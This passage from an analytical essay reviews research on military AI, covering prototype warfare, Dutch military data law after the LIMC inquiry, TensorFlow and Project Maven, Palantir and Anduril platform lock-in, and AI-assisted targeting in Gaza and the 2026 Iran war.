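Supporters of prototype warfare point out that armed forces adapt much faster in war than in peace. In 2019 Toby Whitmarsh, a British major, and Arnel David, an American assistant to the head of the British Army, made this case in War Room, a US Army War College publication. They describe a force in the Middle East that could no longer move freely because of an enemy's new tactic. The unit crowdsourced a solution using sensors and robots, tested it and put it into use. Whitmarsh and David say that this "undoubtedly saved lives", but they withhold the details for security reasons, so readers cannot check the claim. They also hope that deployed operations will become "the ultimate laboratories for innovation", the attitude that worries Hoijtink.

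In *Prototype Warfare in the Maritime Domain*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, Kaushal and Louth (2026) make a fuller case for the idea. They argue that the Royal Navy has too many tasks for its ships and budget. They note that forces in Ukraine have to update their equipment about every six weeks to keep up with the enemy's electronic warfare. A navy keeps its ships for decades, but it can change their sensors, drones and software much faster. Under their proposal, private investors would pay for early prototypes, and sailors would test them and supply data. The state would then help produce the successful ones in large numbers. They also cite evidence that American defence projects cost less when developers tested prototypes in realistic conditions before the formal start of a programme.

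Ukraine is a difficult case for Hoijtink, whose article appeared three months after the full-scale invasion and does not discuss it. The Ukrainians experiment because they were invaded, and more of them could die if procurement were slower.

Kaushal and Louth do share some of her concerns. They recall a French admiral's complaint that an earlier enthusiasm for new naval technology had left his country with "a fleet of experiments". They warn that a peacetime navy may get "mutation without selection", because without fighting it has trouble finding out which prototypes to abandon. Murphy makes a similar point about trials that lead only to more trials, but Kaushal and Louth think better testing and procurement could reduce the problem.

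Their main case study, Subsea Craft, is a weak test of that hope. The company supported the research, and Louth is a non-executive director there. The paper passed blind peer review, and its authors say they worked independently. But one firm's account of how quickly it develops products is little evidence of whether a navy would give up on those that fail. The case for naval prototypes also does not answer the objection to LIMC, because the people whose comments LIMC analysed did not know they were part of an experiment, as sailors testing a new boat do.

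### Dutch law since the inquiry

The commission concluded that the armed forces were stuck between existing rules and new "hybrid" threats (hostile acts short of open war, such as cyberattacks and disinformation), and called for a new legal framework. Gould and colleagues object that the commission responded to a breach of the law by proposing a more flexible law, when it could have demanded more restraint from the military. In their view, this shows that the thinking behind LIMC continued after the centre closed.

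The objection is partly unfair. The commission's first lesson was that the armed forces must never deploy themselves, and it wanted a proper plan, a risk assessment and safeguards for future experiments. But its reasoning has a gap, because it said it took no position on how serious hybrid threats were and then concluded that they required new rules.

Bijleveld's later successor, Kajsa Ollongren, accepted the conclusions. In the Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2023), she called the self-deployment "fundamentally wrong". For the short term, she announced a study of simulated exercises with fictional personal data, and more temporary postings to the MIVD, which works under a separate intelligence law. A follow-up legal report found that the armed forces lacked a statutory basis for acting while they prepare or during the hybrid phases of a conflict, according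 to a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2024). The Ministerie van Defensie then announced a law to fill the gap.

The government sent the bill to parliament in 2026 (Tweede Kamer, *Regels over de gereedstelling van de krijgsmacht (Wet op de defensiegereedheid)*, 2026). It would allow the armed forces to process personal data for training, exercises and experiments. They could also study social trends in their "operational environment", which the bill defines without a geographical limit. This research could not focus on specific people, except in cases such as when a commander seriously suspects someone of endangering the troops. A commander who acted on such a suspicion without instructions would have to stop unless the minister approved within seven days. With the minister's consent, the forces could also use large datasets mostly about people of no interest to them, if the intrusion on privacy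 was limited.

Under these rules, soldiers could probably do much of what unit 109 wanted to do in 2019. The bill deals with preparation, so it does not clearly permit the army to work for civilian authorities on its own initiative, which was the most serious fault at LIMC. But the minister could pass data to the police and mayors where they needed it for their legal duties, which could make it harder to tell preparation from deployment.

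The Raad van State (2026), which advises the government on legislation, accepted the need for new rules. It asked for good supervision, careful coordination with the MIVD and a maximum period for keeping data. The bill now sets that period at two years, which the minister can extend twice by up to two years each time. Stop Wapenhandel (2025), which campaigns against the arms trade, had objected to an earlier version because it would let the minister collect personal data on a much larger scale. The Ministerie van Defensie's *Ontwerp Besluit gegevensverwerking Defensie* (2026), a draft decree dated 3 July 2026 for public consultation, contains more detailed rules. The ministry's data protection officer, who investigated LIMC in 2020 and 2021, would check how the armed forces use their new powers. Parliament would receive the first report within three years.

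## Commercial software in war: TensorFlow, Palantir and Anduril

Armed forces that want to experiment with machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, need data, computing power and tools. In 2022 Hoijtink and Anneroos Planqué-van Hardeveld published an article on where armed forces get these resources. A revised version is a chapter of Planqué-van Hardeveld's doctoral thesis, *Google's expansion into security* (2025). Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld studied the machine learning platform, a set of shared tools, data and ready-made components with which others build and run models, whereas other critical security scholars had concentrated on algorithms. They chose Google's TensorFlow because Google publishes a great deal about it, while armed forces keep their own platforms largely secret. They read its guides, blog and tutorials, watched conference recordings and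 followed an online course on AI.

### What TensorFlow supplied

Google released TensorFlow in 2015 and used it in Search, Translate and Gmail. By the time of the study, it was one of the most widely used platforms of its kind. PayPal used it to detect fraud and Airbnb to sort photos of its listings.

Suppose an army wants software that finds trucks in drone video. It first needs a large set of images in which people have marked the trucks, and labelling them is slow. TensorFlow gave users access to public datasets that others had already labelled. The army's developers must then train a model, which means adjusting it until its predictions match the labels. This can take a lot of computing power. Google's image recognition model NASNet, for example, took thousands of hours of processor time. TensorFlow users could skip much of this by reusing and combining models, or parts of models, that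 other researchers had already trained. They did so through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let developers use software without writing or understanding its code. TensorFlow also had tools for shrinking a finished model to run on devices with little memory or battery life.

The licence allowed anyone to download TensorFlow, change the code and run it without sending data to Google. But Google kept control of the official version. Its engineers released the updates and led decisions on new features. Outsiders who signed an agreement with Google could propose changes, which trusted contributors reviewed. If Google had started the project, a Google employee did the review. People who ran TensorFlow in a browser used Google's servers and so shared their data with the company. Google also gave some researchers time on a large cluster of its chips, but they had to share their code.

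None of this gave Google much control over a user who copied the code, so the Pentagon could have kept using TensorFlow whether or not Google wanted its business.

Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld also object that TensorFlow steered its users towards deep learning, which uses models with many layers of calculation between the data and the prediction. The more layers a model has, the harder it is to work out what it has learned. One TensorFlow tutorial described this as a possible problem in safety-critical uses, and suggested measuring the model's uncertainty so that difficult cases could be passed to human experts. In a targeting system, this would not catch mistakes that the model made with high confidence.

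### Project Maven and the demand for a common platform

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to military data, at first to drone video. In 2018 the press revealed that the project was using Google's TensorFlow. A Google spokesperson said the company was providing open-source software "for non-offensive uses only". More than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the work, arguing that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it in attacks. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The company had played the contract down as worth only $9 million, but leaked emails showed that senior managers expected it to grow to as much as $250 million.

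Maven's staff had trouble with their data from the beginning. Reaper drones burned their position and other readings into the images, and these letters and numbers interfered with the algorithms. Staff brought data to Tampa on hard drives, moved it to one system for sorting and another for labelling, and then copied it back onto portable drives for the laboratory. The early algorithms could draw boxes around people, vehicles and buildings, but only about 50 per cent of their detections were accurate, and they did not reliably distinguish men, women and children. In Afghanistan the software did not recognise women in burkas because its training data had included none. Jack Shanahan, the general in charge, said his team repeatedly retrained the algorithm on such images.

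The team concluded that it needed one place to store data, collect users' feedback and retrain its models. In 2019 the Pentagon's AI centre began work on the Joint Common Foundation, a shared collection of data, code and tools that opened in early 2021. The army and air force built their own platforms, which the Pentagon hoped to link. Military writers imagined "soldier coders" who would adjust algorithms at or near the front. Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld call the spread of such platforms as the base on which armed forces develop and use machine learning the "platformisation of the military". They argue that it makes algorithms more central to military organisations and spreads them to more units and battlefields, which amplifies the violence of algorithmic warfare, though they did not measure any effect on violence.

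Their claim that TensorFlow served as the Pentagon's model is plausible but hard to prove. The Joint Common Foundation resembled TensorFlow, and its backers also promised to "democratize" access to data and tools. But most of the accounts of Maven's troubles date from 2020, so they are better evidence of the lessons officers drew later than of why the Pentagon hired Google. An organisation with scattered data and models that need constant retraining would probably want a shared system even if TensorFlow had never existed.

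Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld could not establish what Google did for Maven. It was unclear from The Verge's reporting whether Google's engineers had merely explained how to use TensorFlow or had developed algorithms with drone footage. They also could not find out exactly which kinds of object the software looked for.

They also argue that outside developers who improve TensorFlow become "to some extent, complicit" in making military technology. Google later sold the Pentagon a speech recognition service that relied on TensorFlow, and so profited from these developers' work. But developers who improved the code before 2018 had little reason to expect this, and under the licence they could not stop an army from using it. Google had more responsibility because it chose to take the contracts.

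They write that after the protests, Google worked with the military indirectly through start-ups, which attract less attention. One of Google's investment funds put $10 million into Labelbox, which helps customers label training data. Labelbox won a US Air Force contract a year later. A single investment in a company with many possible customers is weak evidence of a strategy. Stronger evidence comes from The Intercept, which found that Google gave several start-ups money, training data and engineering help, and that some of them supplied the military.

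### Palantir, Anduril and the risk of lock-in

In February 2025, Hoijtink and van der Kist turned to Palantir and Anduril, companies that specialise in defence and openly seek military work. Palantir is best known for data analysis and Anduril for autonomous systems. Both sell software platforms that others can build on.

Anduril's platform, Lattice, combines data from many sensors and databases and is meant to speed up military decisions. The company offers outside developers a kit for writing Lattice applications. This creates a network effect, because new applications make Lattice more useful to the forces that have it, and new customers give developers more reason to write for it. Anduril also buys start-ups and connects their products to Lattice, and it uses its hardware as a "Trojan horse" to get its software into the Pentagon. Palantir sends engineers to work alongside military staff,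 train them and adapt the software to their needs. The early leaders attract the most venture capital, which they can use to buy competitors.

Hoijtink and van der Kist expect this to lead to a monopoly or a market with only a few sellers, and to lock-in, where customers cannot easily switch suppliers. An army that has connected its sensors to one platform, trained its staff on it and built its own applications there would have to redo much of that work to switch. The openness of the software would not help much, because an application written for Lattice would still need Lattice to run. Hoijtink and van der Kist are mainly concerned about political control, because a government that cannot easily leave a supplier has less power to make that supplier follow rules, such as those under discussion in REAIM, the international initiative on responsible military AI.

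They argue largely by analogy with Facebook, Uber and Amazon, which serve millions of customers with little bargaining power. Defence ministries, by contrast, are few and large, and can write contracts that give them ownership of their data and require the software to work with competing products. Maven continued without Google and now runs on Palantir's software, although it was still a small pilot project when Google left.

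Leaving would be harder now. In April 2026 the consultancy Verdantix reported in *What The US Department Of War's Palantir Deal Says About AI Defence* (2026) that the Pentagon was making Maven a long-term programme across its services. *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026), a Dutch news summary by Kort.news, reported that Palantir's Maven Smart System was fully operational at NATO by July, that France's intelligence service had recently stopped using Palantir, that the Netherlands was still evaluating Maven and that no European alternative existed. France's decision shows that at least one state customer could leave. The lack of an alternative also makes states dependent, but it is a different problem from lock-in. A good European competitor would solve it only for states that could afford to switch.

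Hoijtink and van der Kist think companies also gain influence through the stories they tell about war. In a 2023 promotional video, Palantir showed a fictional officer monitoring Eastern Europe and planning operations with a chatbot. The video did not mention that such chatbots can be unpredictable or that people tend to trust them too much. Robin Vanderborght, a political scientist at Antwerp, and Anna Nadibaidze examined similar videos in *Military demonstrations as digital spectacles* (2025). These videos promoted Lattice and TITAN, a ground station for processing intelligence and supporting targeting that the US Army paid Palantir about $178 million to develop. Vanderborght and Nadibaidze argue that the companies use such videos to present themselves as authorities on future war, while leaving out civilian deaths and technical failures. The videos are good evidence of what the companies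 promise, but not of whether buyers believed it.

### The companies' case for competition

The companies reply that the defence market was already closed and that they are opening it. They say governments centrally plan a few large, expensive weapons and buy them from a handful of contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. Under their alternative, firms that start with software would compete to supply smaller and cheaper autonomous systems. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, argued for reform in "The Defense Reformation", published in October 2024 on a website inspired by Martin Luther's theses. He began by declaring that America was in "an undeclared state of emergency", as Glickman recounts in *The War Over Defense Tech* (2025). He has also blamed excessive regulation and bureaucracy for the West's failure to deter China, according to the Brennan Center's *Business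 of Military AI*. The German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (2026) argues more calmly that war increasingly requires large numbers of cheap systems, which start-ups and commercial firms can develop and produce quickly.

Figures that Hoijtink and van der Kist cite partly support the companies. US military and intelligence agencies awarded major technology firms at least $53 billion in contracts between 2019 and 2022, while US defence spending was $916 billion in 2023 alone. The newcomers were far from dominating the whole market, but they could still dominate military software, which is what worries Hoijtink and van der Kist.

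Companies that bring competition to a market can also later reduce it. Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde (2026) note in *Europe at the Crossroads of DefTech* that Palantir and Anduril launched a consortium in December 2024 to bid for Pentagon contracts. Together they may be better able to challenge the established contractors, but they have less reason to compete with each other.

Procurement records would help to show who is right. If the companies are right, several firms should bid when a software contract comes up for renewal, prices should fall, and armed forces should be able to replace a supplier within a reasonable time. If Hoijtink and van der Kist are right, more renewals should have a single bidder, and forces unhappy with their software should keep it because moving their data and applications would cost too much. An account of what France spent on leaving Palantir, and what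 it lost, would be especially useful. Hoijtink and van der Kist offer no evidence of this kind, most of which probably did not exist yet in early 2025.

### The laws of war, from design to approval

Legal scholars have mostly asked whether armed forces use AI lawfully. Hoijtink and Jaarsma argue that scholars should also examine how companies design it, including the culture of the organisations involved. For example, a developer might decide how certain the software must be before it marks someone as a possible fighter. That choice affects later strikes, but a lawyer who reviews only the strikes may never learn of it.

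This does not mean that companies should interpret the law. *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, stresses that states are responsible for respecting the laws of war, and questions whether companies can turn legal texts into technical requirements or tests. States would therefore need their own experts and access to the design. A supplier has less reason to grant that access if the state cannot switch to another. The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap because it exempts military and national security uses, so a platform like Palantir's can operate in both areas "without meaningful EU oversight", according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026).

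Hoijtink also doubts that human approval is a sufficient safeguard, and she explained why in *Gaza war*, an April 2024 article in The Conversation written with Gould and Linde Arentze of Utrecht University. They relied on reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call about 13 Israeli officials who had worked with three targeting systems. The systems reportedly estimated how likely a person was to belong to Hamas (Lavender), whether a building housed such a person (Gospel) and whether that person had come home (Where's Daddy?). The signs of membership included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Civilians who flee bombing also change addresses and give their phones to relatives, so the war could make them look suspicious.

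Officers reportedly accepted Lavender's suggestions quickly because a manual check of several hundred had found 90 per cent of them accurate. At its peak, Lavender had marked 37,000 people. If the same rate held, it had marked about 3,700 of them wrongly, though the reports do not establish how many of those the army attacked. Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink argue that any fairly high accuracy figure encourages officers to trust the machine and rubber-stamp its output. The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. The Guardian later published a video in which a senior official of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described using machine learning to help find Hamas targets. The video weakens the denial but does not confirm the details about Lavender.

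In these articles Hoijtink and her co-authors want scrutiny of the companies, of officers' working conditions and of what civilians go through. They also want researchers to discuss the ethics of military use with the machine learning community. They say less about which rules governments should adopt, and do not propose a ban on targeting software or particular terms for government contracts.

### The study of Ukraine and Gaza

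Hoijtink and Gould designed their study of Ukraine and Gaza to produce first-hand evidence. In their view, international relations scholars have written mostly about what algorithms might do in future wars, and nobody has systematically studied the impact of these algorithms. They will follow the software from its makers to the civilians it affects. They also plan a "think tool" for the public alongside the virtual reality experience.

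The University of Antwerp describes the design of the study but lists no findings. The article on Palantir and Anduril came out of Hoijtink's Platform Wars project. Hoijtink and Arentze also gave a talk on Ukraine as a laboratory for algorithmic warfare, which Utrecht University announced as *Lecture Marijn Hoijtink and Linde Arentze*. They planned to discuss what others can learn from Ukraine and how its wartime partnerships with companies might affect its democracy in the long run.

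Connecting a particular strike with a particular piece of software will be the hardest step. Civilians can describe what a strike did to them, and programmers can explain what they built, but only the army's own records would show whether an algorithm suggested the target. Comparing strikes within one war that did and did not start with an algorithm's suggestion would be more informative than comparing the two wars. Ukraine is defending itself against an invading army, while Israel has bombed a densely populated territory, so the harm would differ even if both used the same software.

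### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States used Maven on a large scale in the war on Iran that it and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Kort.news reported that Jessica Dorsey, who works with Hoijtink and Gould on algorithmic warfare, called the system's speed worrying and pointed to 5,000 targets hit in 96 hours.

Besides Maven, the military used another commercial product, the AI model Grok from Elon Musk's company. The US Justice Department wrote that Grok had helped the military use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in a short time, according to NPO Radio 1's *Amerikaans leger gebruikte AI-model Grok van Musk voor aanvallen op Iran* (2026). Hoijtink and van der Kist had predicted a year earlier that military use of such language models would keep increasing.

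People still approve the targets but may have little else to do. In May 2026, Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes (2026) that parts of the software behind Maven could be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet.
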